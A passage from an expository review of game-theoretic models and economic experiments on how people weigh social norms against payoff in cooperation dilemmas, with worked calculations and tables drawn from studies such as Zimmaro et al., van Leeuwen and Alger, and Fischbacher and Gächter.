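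In the donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, this produces a chessboard pattern of egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators. A player surrounded by cooperators gets 3 from each neighbour as an egoist defector, but only 2 by cooperating. A player surrounded by defectors gets 0 by defecting. As a fraternal cooperator, that player earns −1 and the neighbour earns 3, so the player's utility is the average, 1. Exploited players keep cooperating because their utility includes what their neighbours gain from them.

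Everyone would cooperate if all players were fraternal, but letting them choose their attitude halves the level of cooperation. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, this choice eliminates cooperation. The chessboard pattern requires S+T > 2P, a condition that fails in the game with R = 0.7 and P = 0.6, so everyone defects.

The model also implies that people adopt whichever values make their situation feel best. This may be how some people come to terms with being exploited, but it is probably not how most people acquire a conscience.

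Players can also judge others by their own standards when learning from them. In *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2024), groups of five play a public goods game in which contributions of 1 are multiplied by r and shared equally. Self-regarding players compare their own payoff with another player's. Other-regarding players also compare what each of them brings to their co-players, with a weight of u. A player who copies another adopts both their action and their preference.

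In a large well-mixed population where contributions are equally productive for both types, self-regarding players contribute only if r is above 5. Other-regarding players can sustain contributions if r is above 5(1−u/2), which is 2.5 when u = 1. Suppose r = 3 and u = 1. Each contribution returns 0.6 to the contributor, so a self-regarding free-rider would lose 0.4 by contributing. An other-regarding contributor who stopped would reduce each co-player's payoff by 0.6. The contributor is therefore less likely to switch. At the noise level used by Wang and Szolnoki, the free-rider copies the contributor 1.8% of the time, and the contributor copies the free-rider 0.25% of the time. Contributors spread as a result, although they earn 0.4 less than free-riders with the same number of contributing co-players.

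### Saying and doing

Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025) separate what people do from what they say is right in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*. In their model, two people share a problem, such as a blocked driveway. Solving it is worth b to each of them and costs a total of c, which they split equally if both cooperate. With b = 1/2 and c = 3/4, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 0.5, R = 0.125, P = 0 and S = −0.25.

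Each player cooperates with probability p and, separately, says that cooperating is right with probability q. Otherwise, the player says that defecting is right. The utility is

u = (1−ψ) × payoff + ψ × [(1−τ)A + τ(θB + (1−θ)C)],

where ψ is the norm weight and

- A is 1 if the player's statement matches their own action (coherence),
- B is 1 if the statement matches the partner's action (conformity to a descriptive norm),
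- C is 1 if the statement matches the partner's statement (conformity to an injunctive norm).

Each of these is otherwise 0. The number τ sets the weight of conformity relative to coherence, and θ sets the weight of the descriptive norm relative to the injunctive one. Conformity applies only to what people say, so it gives them no direct reason to cooperate. Coherence connects their words to their actions, but it rewards a defector who defends defection as much as a cooperator who defends cooperation.

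Suppose that everyone says cooperating is right and cares only about coherence, so that τ = 0. If the others cooperate with probability p, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 + 0.125p and raises their norm score by 1. The two balance when ψ = (1−ψ)(0.25 + 0.125p), which gives

p = 2(5ψ−1)/(1−ψ).

| Norm weight ψ | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.22 | 26% |
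| 0.238 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.273 (3/11) or more | 100% |

Cooperation rates below 50% are not stable. People who defect more often than they cooperate are more coherent if they say that defecting is right, so they stop defending cooperation. Stable cooperation therefore starts at a rate of 50%, when ψ is about 0.238, and reaches 100% when ψ is about 0.27.

### The honest defector

The calculation assumes that people keep saying cooperation is right. If players can change their words and actions together, cooperation is not a best response at τ = 0 for any ψ below 1, because a player who defects and openly defends defection gets the full norm score and the higher payoff.

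The table shows how two kinds of defector would fare among full cooperators when ψ = 0.5 and τ = 0. The cooperators have a payoff of 0.125 and a utility of 0.5625. The last two columns give the probability that a cooperator copies the defector, calculated with the formula and selection strength from the simulations (β = 10).

| Defector | Payoff | Utility | Copied by payoff | Copied by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
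| Says cooperating is right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% | 4% |
| Says defecting is right | 0.5 | 0.75 | 98% | 87% |

Copying by utility protects cooperation from hypocrites but not from honest defectors. Conformity can keep honest defectors out, because their statements clash with everyone else's. A cooperating population resists both hypocrites and honest defectors if ψτ/(1−ψ) and ψ(1−τ)/(1−ψ) both exceed c/2, which is 0.375 here. When conformity and coherence count equally, ψ must be above 3/7, or about 0.43.

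In the simulations, mutations are too small to turn a cooperator into an honest defector in one step. At ψ = 0.5 and τ = 0, a cooperator who reduced p and q by equal amounts would lose utility until both had fallen below about 19%. A population can therefore remain cooperative even though a large enough change would make any of its members better off.

If players copied others based on payoff alone, the norm weight would not matter, because players in this model inherit or copy their actions. Either kind of defector would replace the same cooperators, and players' statements would drift at random. Payoff can favour concern for others under some conditions, as in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), where players have perfect information.

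### Groups that split

Zimmaro and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. Each simulation had 100 players with random starting traits and lasted 10,000 generations. In each generation, one player compares their utility with another's and may copy all of that player's evolving traits, and this happens 100 times. They call this "payoff-based imitation", but their payoff includes the norm score. Each evolving trait then mutates with a probability of 5%, by at most 0.05 in either direction.

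They first kept ψ fixed and let p, q and τ evolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1/2 and c = 3/4, the results depended on ψ and on the kind of norm:

- When ψ was low and norms were descriptive, people came to defect and to say that defecting was right.
- When ψ was close to 0.5, a population could end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on where it started.
- When norms were injunctive, a third outcome was possible, in which people cared only about conformity, agreed that cooperating was right, and hardly ever did it.
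- When norms were descriptive and ψ was close to 0.5, a population sometimes split into two lasting groups.

In a split population, both groups say that cooperating is right. The larger group cares about coherence and cooperates, while the smaller group cares about conformity and defects. At ψ = 0.5, the two groups have equal utility when two thirds of the population cooperate. Cooperators then have an average payoff of 0 and defectors 0.33, but the defectors' norm score is only 0.67 because their statements match their partners' actions only when they meet a cooperator. If defectors become more common, their norm score and payoff both fall, so their share shrinks again. Such splits were rare in the Prisoner's Dilemma but common in the snowdrift game, where b is larger than c, so cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting if the partner defects.

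### When the norm weight evolves

Zimmaro and colleagues then let the norm weight ψ evolve instead of τ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with τ = 0, ψ rose towards 1 whether everyone in the population cooperated or everyone defected.

Norm weights rise in this model because the norm score is larger than the payoff, whatever the norm recommends. A coherent cooperator among other cooperators has a norm score of 1 and a payoff of 0.125, so their utility is 0.125 + 0.875ψ, where ψ is their norm weight. Players with ψ = 0.5 and ψ = 0.9 act in the same way and earn the same payoff, but the first has a utility of 0.56 and the second 0.91, so the first copies the second with a probability of 97%.

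If all payoffs were ten times larger, each cooperator would earn 1.25. Their utility would be 1.25 − 0.25ψ, so selection would reduce ψ, and once ψ fell below about 0.79, cooperation would start to decline. The outcome therefore depends on how many units of payoff satisfying the norm is worth, which the model sets by assumption. Wang and Szolnoki's model avoids part of this difficulty because each learner judges both players by the same standard, whereas Zimmaro and colleagues' players compare their own satisfaction with someone else's even when the two care about different things.

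The same comparison explains the clearest split in the simulations. In a snowdrift game with b = 3/2 and c = 1, all five traits could evolve, and the population divided into these groups:

| | Norm-followers | Payoff maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 65% | 34% |
| Average norm weight | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| Probability of cooperating | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Probability of saying that cooperating is right | 99.9% | 56% |

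The norm-followers get a utility of 1 whatever their partners do. The payoff maximisers' utility is 1.5 times the share of cooperators, so the two groups' utilities are equal when two thirds cooperate, which is close to the simulated result. The payoff maximisers' statements don't affect their utility and therefore drift.

Making cooperation more valuable can then reduce it. When Zimmaro and colleagues raised b from 1 to 3 in a population that began by cooperating, keeping c at two thirds of b, cooperation fell. A norm-follower's utility cannot exceed 1, but a lone payoff maximiser among cooperators gets b, so payoff maximisers can invade once b is above 1.

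If players in the game with b = 3/2 chose whom to copy by payoff alone, the cooperators' share would fall further. When two thirds of the population cooperate, cooperators earn 0.83 and defectors earn 1, so defectors would spread until only half of the population cooperated and everyone earned 0.75.

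## What experiments with people show about norm motives

Nearly all the models so far assume that people weigh a norm against payoff, and that some people give the norm more weight than others do. Economists and psychologists test these assumptions by paying volunteers to play the games. The players are usually anonymous strangers who meet once, so cooperating cannot earn them a reputation or a favour in return.

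### Replies to cooperation and defection

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) report an experiment with 136 participants at Tilburg University. Six of its 18 games were one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other then responded. Every participant decided what to do as first mover, how to reply to cooperation and how to reply to defection. Participants were paid for one randomly drawn game, at 17 cents a point.

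The table shows the payoffs in points and the share of participants who cooperated. The last two columns, which are not from the study, show each game's compassion thresholds c₁ and c₀, the norm weights above which a compassionate player would cooperate.

| T, R, P, S | Cooperate as first mover | Cooperate with a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | c₁ (with a cooperator) | c₀ (with a defector) |
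|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 18% | 15% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 24% | 20% | 6% | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 29% | 31% | 3% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 35% | 29% | 13% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 30% | 40% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 43% | 50% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All six games | 30% | 31% | 6% | | |

Cooperation by first movers is weak evidence of a norm motive, because it can raise their own expected payoff. In the last game, half of the participants returned cooperation, so a first mover could expect 47.5 points from cooperating and only 32 from defecting. But the 31% of second movers who cooperated with a cooperator gave up between 5 and 45 points, depending on the game, and could gain nothing by it.

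A second mover is in much the same position as a player in Mintz and Fu's model, who sees the partner's default before choosing. Second movers' replies to cooperation look like the choices of people who put different weights on the norm. As the weight needed for cooperation falls from 0.56 to 0.08, the share who cooperate rises from 15% to 50%, with one small reversal.

Compassion does not explain how people responded to defection. In the first four games S+T is larger than R+P, so compassionate players should be more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. In the third game, for example, a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 15 points and raises the defector's payoff by 65, while a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 25 points and raises the cooperator's payoff by 55. Yet 3% cooperated with the defector and 31% with the cooperator. People seem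 to care about a partner's payoff mainly when the partner has cooperated.

A dislike of unequal payoffs explains both kinds of reply. In a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a person's utility falls by β times the difference in payoffs if they earn more than their partner, and by α times the difference if they earn less. Someone with this utility cooperates with a cooperator if β is above (T−R)/(T−S), the same threshold as c₁. But nobody with a positive α cooperates with a defector, because cooperating would earn them fewer points than defecting and fewer than their partner.

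This fits poorly with the evolutionary argument, because cooperation invaded Mintz and Fu's simulated populations only under norms that make some players cooperate with defectors. These participants replied more in line with reciprocity or equity. The 6% who cooperated with defectors might be enough for cooperation to start spreading, but some of them may have chosen carelessly.

### Conditional cooperation in public goods games

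Games with a common fund provide a second test of the norm functions. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied 140 students in Zurich who played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the fund. Each token contributed gave 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them.

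The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. To give them a reason to answer truthfully, the experimenters drew one member of each group at random and took that member's contribution from the table. The other three each contributed a single amount they had chosen without knowing what anyone else would do.

| Type | Share | Answers in the table |
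|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 55% | Contribute more when others contribute more |
| Free riders | 23% | Contribute nothing in any case |
| Triangle contributors | 12% | Rise with others' contributions up to a point, then fall |
| Unclassifiable | 10% | No clear pattern |

Compassion and universalizability cannot explain the largest group, whose contributions rise with the others' average. A token always costs the player 0.6 and gives the others 1.2, so a person with either norm would contribute the same amount whatever the others gave, as in the donation game. Reciprocity and equity do produce rising contributions, because a player who matches the others' average contribution also earns the same as they do on average. None of the four norm functions produces the triangle pattern.

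Later studies have found similar shares. In the comparison group of a brain-stimulation experiment reported in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 53.6% were conditional cooperators and 21.4% free riders. Conditional cooperators also made up a little over half of the Zurich students, counting together those who filled in the table before ten rounds of ordinary play and those who did so afterwards.

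In each of those ten rounds, the computer formed new groups, and the students also estimated what the others would contribute. Contributions and estimates fell in all six sessions, and contributions were nearly always below the estimates. Fischbacher and Gächter predicted each student's contribution by looking up the student's estimate in the student's own table. These predictions were clearly related to what the students contributed, although the estimates also had a separate effect on contributions.

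Simulations based on the data showed why contributions declined. Students adjusted their estimates part of the way towards what they had just seen, which on its own would not lower contributions. But on average they matched only part of what they expected others to give. Suppose everyone contributes 80% of what they expect, and each new estimate is halfway between the last estimate and the last contribution. If people begin by expecting 10 tokens, contributions fall from 8 tokens in the first round to about 3 in the tenth. Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions can decline even without free riders.

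The smooth reciprocity function describes the average student better than the version with a sharp point, because only the smooth one makes players fall slightly short of each other, as the average student does.

Alternatively, people may begin confused and gradually learn that free riding pays. The Zurich students had to answer ten questions about the incentives correctly before starting, which makes confusion unlikely. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, in which contributions recovered when the game restarted. People who had merely learned to free ride would have had no reason to contribute again.

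### When the wording changes the choice

All the norm functions compared so far depend on payoffs or on how closely two strategies match, so renaming the options cannot change what they recommend. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* reviews experiments in which renaming them changed what people did:

- Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma depended on whether the experimenters called it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". It also differed between options called "I cooperate" and "I cheat" and options called A and B.
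- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. People refused more often when the label was "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was "reducing the proposer's payoff".
- In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total if it was labelled "more generous", and more chose equality if it was labelled "more fair".

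The Prisoner's Dilemma results are the least decisive. A friendly name for the game may lead players to expect more cooperation, and conditional cooperators who expect more will also cooperate more, even if their norm depends only on payoffs. Expectations about others' behaviour cannot explain the other two results, because the responder already knows the offer and nobody else moves in the trade-off game.

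Options that people don't use can also affect their choices. In a 2007 experiment by the economist John List, a dictator had 10 dollars, the recipient had 5, and the dictator could give away up to 5. About 70% gave something, and many gave 2.50. When List also let dictators take 1 dollar from the recipient, the cluster at 2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, though only 20% took the dollar. Some people who would have given now kept everything, although the payoffs from giving and keeping had not changed.

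Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, argue that people in such experiments follow their personal norms, and that words and options change what those norms recommend. They propose the utility

u(a) = w(π(a)) + μP(a),

where π(a) is the person's own monetary payoff from action a, w is the value they place on that money, P(a) is how right they consider the action, and μ is how much they care about doing what is right. The last of these corresponds to the norm weight. Researchers can estimate the average μ by asking people to rate each action and checking how well the ratings predict their choices.

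Evidence that the norm is personal comes mainly from anonymous play. In dictator games, telling players what other people thought they should do made them more generous only when their choices were public. Asking players what they themselves considered morally right increased giving even in private, and the effect carried over to a Prisoner's Dilemma played afterwards. In an online experiment with real charities, asking the same question increased donations by 44%.

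Other people's approval also has some influence. Capraro and Perc acknowledge that reminding people of it increases cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because the reminder also brings their own convictions to mind. They cite a working paper on the trade-off game in which some participants followed one kind of norm and others followed the other when the two conflicted. A utility with a separate term for each kind of norm, like Gavrilets's five-term utility, can represent this.

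P(a) is flexible enough to fit any behaviour if researchers infer it from the choices it is supposed to explain, so the theory makes predictions only when they measure the ratings separately for each wording. The ratings may also be partly excuses, as Gavrilets and colleagues cite studies in which people distorted their beliefs about norms to justify selfish choices. Several experiments also failed to replicate one wording effect, in which dictators leave the recipient with more when the money starts out in the recipient's hands.

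Even a correct P(a) would predict little without the weight μ. In one experiment in the review, 81% of participants said that cooperating was the morally right choice in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Tilburg experiment, a much smaller share returned a partner's cooperation, even when doing so lowered their payoff by only 5 points. The two experiments used different people and payoffs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who accept the norm give it a small weight.

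The critique also applies to *Homo moralis*. If p(x,x) is the money a player would earn if both players made the same choice, renaming the options doesn't change its value. If p(x,x) is something else, the theory needs to define it.

### Estimating the weight on Kantian morality

The Tilburg experiment used neutral labels throughout, so motives that depend on payoffs can be compared separately from the effects of wording. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated a utility function with a weight κ on what the person would earn if both players used the same strategy, and the two inequality terms α and β. They used all 18 games, six each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game.

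The trust games show how the method separates Kantian morality from concern about the partner's payoff. The first player can leave both players with 30 points or invest. If the first player invests, the second can give back, so that both get R, or keep the money, which leaves the first with 10 and the second with 90. If first players are certain that the partner would keep the money and care only about the payoffs they expect, their own and the partner's, R does not affect whether they invest. But if they would give back in the second player's role and also ask what would happen if both players did as they do, a larger R makes investing more attractive.

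When R rose from 50 to 70, the share of participants who invested rose from 18% to 46%. However, participants also expected more partners to give back (31% instead of 19%), which would make even a selfish person more willing to invest. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore asked participants for their expectations in every game and accounted for them.

For 24 of the 136 participants, at least one estimate was too extreme to be credible, probably because these participants chose erratically or followed some other rule. Among the remaining 112, the median κ was 0.10 and the estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When van Leeuwen and Alger divided people into two types, κ was 0.10 for both. The larger type, about 62% of people, disliked being either ahead or behind. The other 38% disliked only being behind, and in the Prisoner's Dilemmas they chose to defect in every role 84% of the time.

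A weight of 0.1 has little effect on its own. In the donation game, a person with this weight whose only other motive is payoff would cooperate only if the benefit were more than ten times the cost. In the game with T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6 and S = 0, universalizability turns people into conditional cooperators only at weights above 0.75, which is higher than any of the 112 estimates. Another norm would have to explain Mintz and Fu's conditional cooperators in that game.

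To see which motives help predict behaviour, van Leeuwen and Alger used 17 games to estimate how much weight each person gave to each motive, then used those weights to predict the person's behaviour in the eighteenth. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time.

| Motives included | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 48.8% |
| Own payoff and inequality | 55.2% |
| Own payoff, inequality and Kantian morality | 55.5% |
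| Own payoff, inequality and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

Adding inequality to the model clearly improves its predictions, while adding Kantian morality barely helps, though it improves the fit to the choices used in the estimation about as much as reciprocity does. If the model assumes that participants dislike risk, the average κ doubles to 0.20, and Kantian morality substantially improves the predictions in the versions with one or two types. In those estimates, however, a large minority of participants appear to enjoy being ahead of others.

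Reciprocity here means that a person's dislike of inequality depends on how the partner has behaved. It predicts best, but the estimates for one of the two types have an odd sign. These people seem to mind being behind less when the partner has treated them badly, the opposite of ordinary resentment.

The ultimatum games give the clearest evidence that people have motives other than payoff and Kantian morality. A player with only those two motives and κ = 0.2 would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. In the experiment, about half proposed an equal split, and 19% refused a division of 85 to 15 even though refusing left both players with 10.

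Under Alger and Weibull's theorem, a κ of 0.1 would be stable if assortativity were also 0.1, which is less than half the value for half-siblings. Van Leeuwen and Alger instead cite a later theoretical result that predicts a mixture of self-interest, Kantian morality and either altruism or spite. Their estimates are consistent with this prediction, but many other histories could have produced the same mixture.

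### Agreeing about the norm and acting differently

The estimates do not show whether people behave differently because they believe in different norms or because they care about the same norm to different degrees. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 575 participants, some of whom made choices while others judged them.

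In one version of the task, a player could take a bonus by wiping out another person's points. In the other, a lottery had already wiped out the points, and the player could either take the bonus or give it up to restore them. The final payoffs were the same in both versions.

The 75 judges earned money for guessing how most other participants would rate each choice. On a scale from 0 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), they rated unselfish choices 0.82 on average and selfish ones 0.26, and they largely agreed with each other. They also judged destroying points about 7% more harshly than failing to restore them, which a norm based only on final payoffs cannot explain.

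Behaviour varied much more than judgements did. Another 70 people played the game for money and chose the unselfish option 33% of the time on average, with individual rates from 0% to 100%. They became more selfish as the bonus grew and less selfish as the other person had more to lose, as a compassionate player would. People mostly agreed in their judgements but behaved very differently, which supports the assumption that they hold the same norm but give it different weights.

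But a single weight is not enough to describe them. Lugrin and colleagues grouped people by the motives behind their judgements and choices and found four types:

- Unconditionally selfish people never choose the unselfish option.
- Cost-sensitive people choose it unless it costs them too much.
- Efficiency-sensitive people choose whatever gives the largest total.
- Harm-sensitive people put avoiding harm to others first.

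An efficiency-sensitive person resembles a compassionate player with a norm weight of 0.5. But people who care about efficiency and people who care about harm value different things, and no change in v can represent that difference. The four types also responded very differently when Lugrin and colleagues showed them groups that judged or followed the norm more strictly or more loosely. In Mintz and Fu's model, everyone has the same norm function, and a partner's behaviour can affect a player's choices but not the norm itself.

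The effect of a norm also depends on what kind of information people have about it. In a field experiment on littering, people littered more where there was already litter, although they presumably knew that others disapproved. In the trade-off game, by contrast, people followed their own convictions when these conflicted with what others did. Gavrilets and colleagues add that telling people both what their peers do and what their peers believe has a stronger effect than the two messages have separately.

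### Inheritance, recognition and selection

Models of norm internalisation assume that people inherit a sensitivity to norms and learn the norms themselves from their society. A study of eight societies by House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, fits this assumption. Adults' generosity depended on what people in their own society judged to be right. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed in a similar way in all eight societies. Differences between societies in how children treated others appeared in middle childhood, as that responsiveness grew.

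A shared pattern of development does not show that sensitivity to norms is genetic, since adults in every society teach children to follow rules. The pattern also describes only the average child. For norm weights to evolve, children must resemble their parents in how far they differ from that average. House and colleagues studied how societies differ and how children change with age, not whether children resemble their parents in this way.

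The experiments also provide little evidence on whether people can recognise one another's dispositions. In the Tilburg Prisoner's Dilemmas, participants expected 33% of first movers to cooperate, and 30% did. They predicted the group's behaviour well, but they played anonymously and could not tell whether a particular partner was likely to cooperate. Mintz and Fu's conditional cooperators depend on that ability.

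Contributions decline in public goods games, as cooperators do under the replicator equation, but for a different reason. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, students learned only their group's total contribution after each round, so they could not identify and copy the highest earner. They contributed less over time because they came to expect less from others and gave a little less than they expected others to give. Their preferences did not need to change, whereas in the evolutionary models cooperation disappears because people with one strategy or preference replace people with another.
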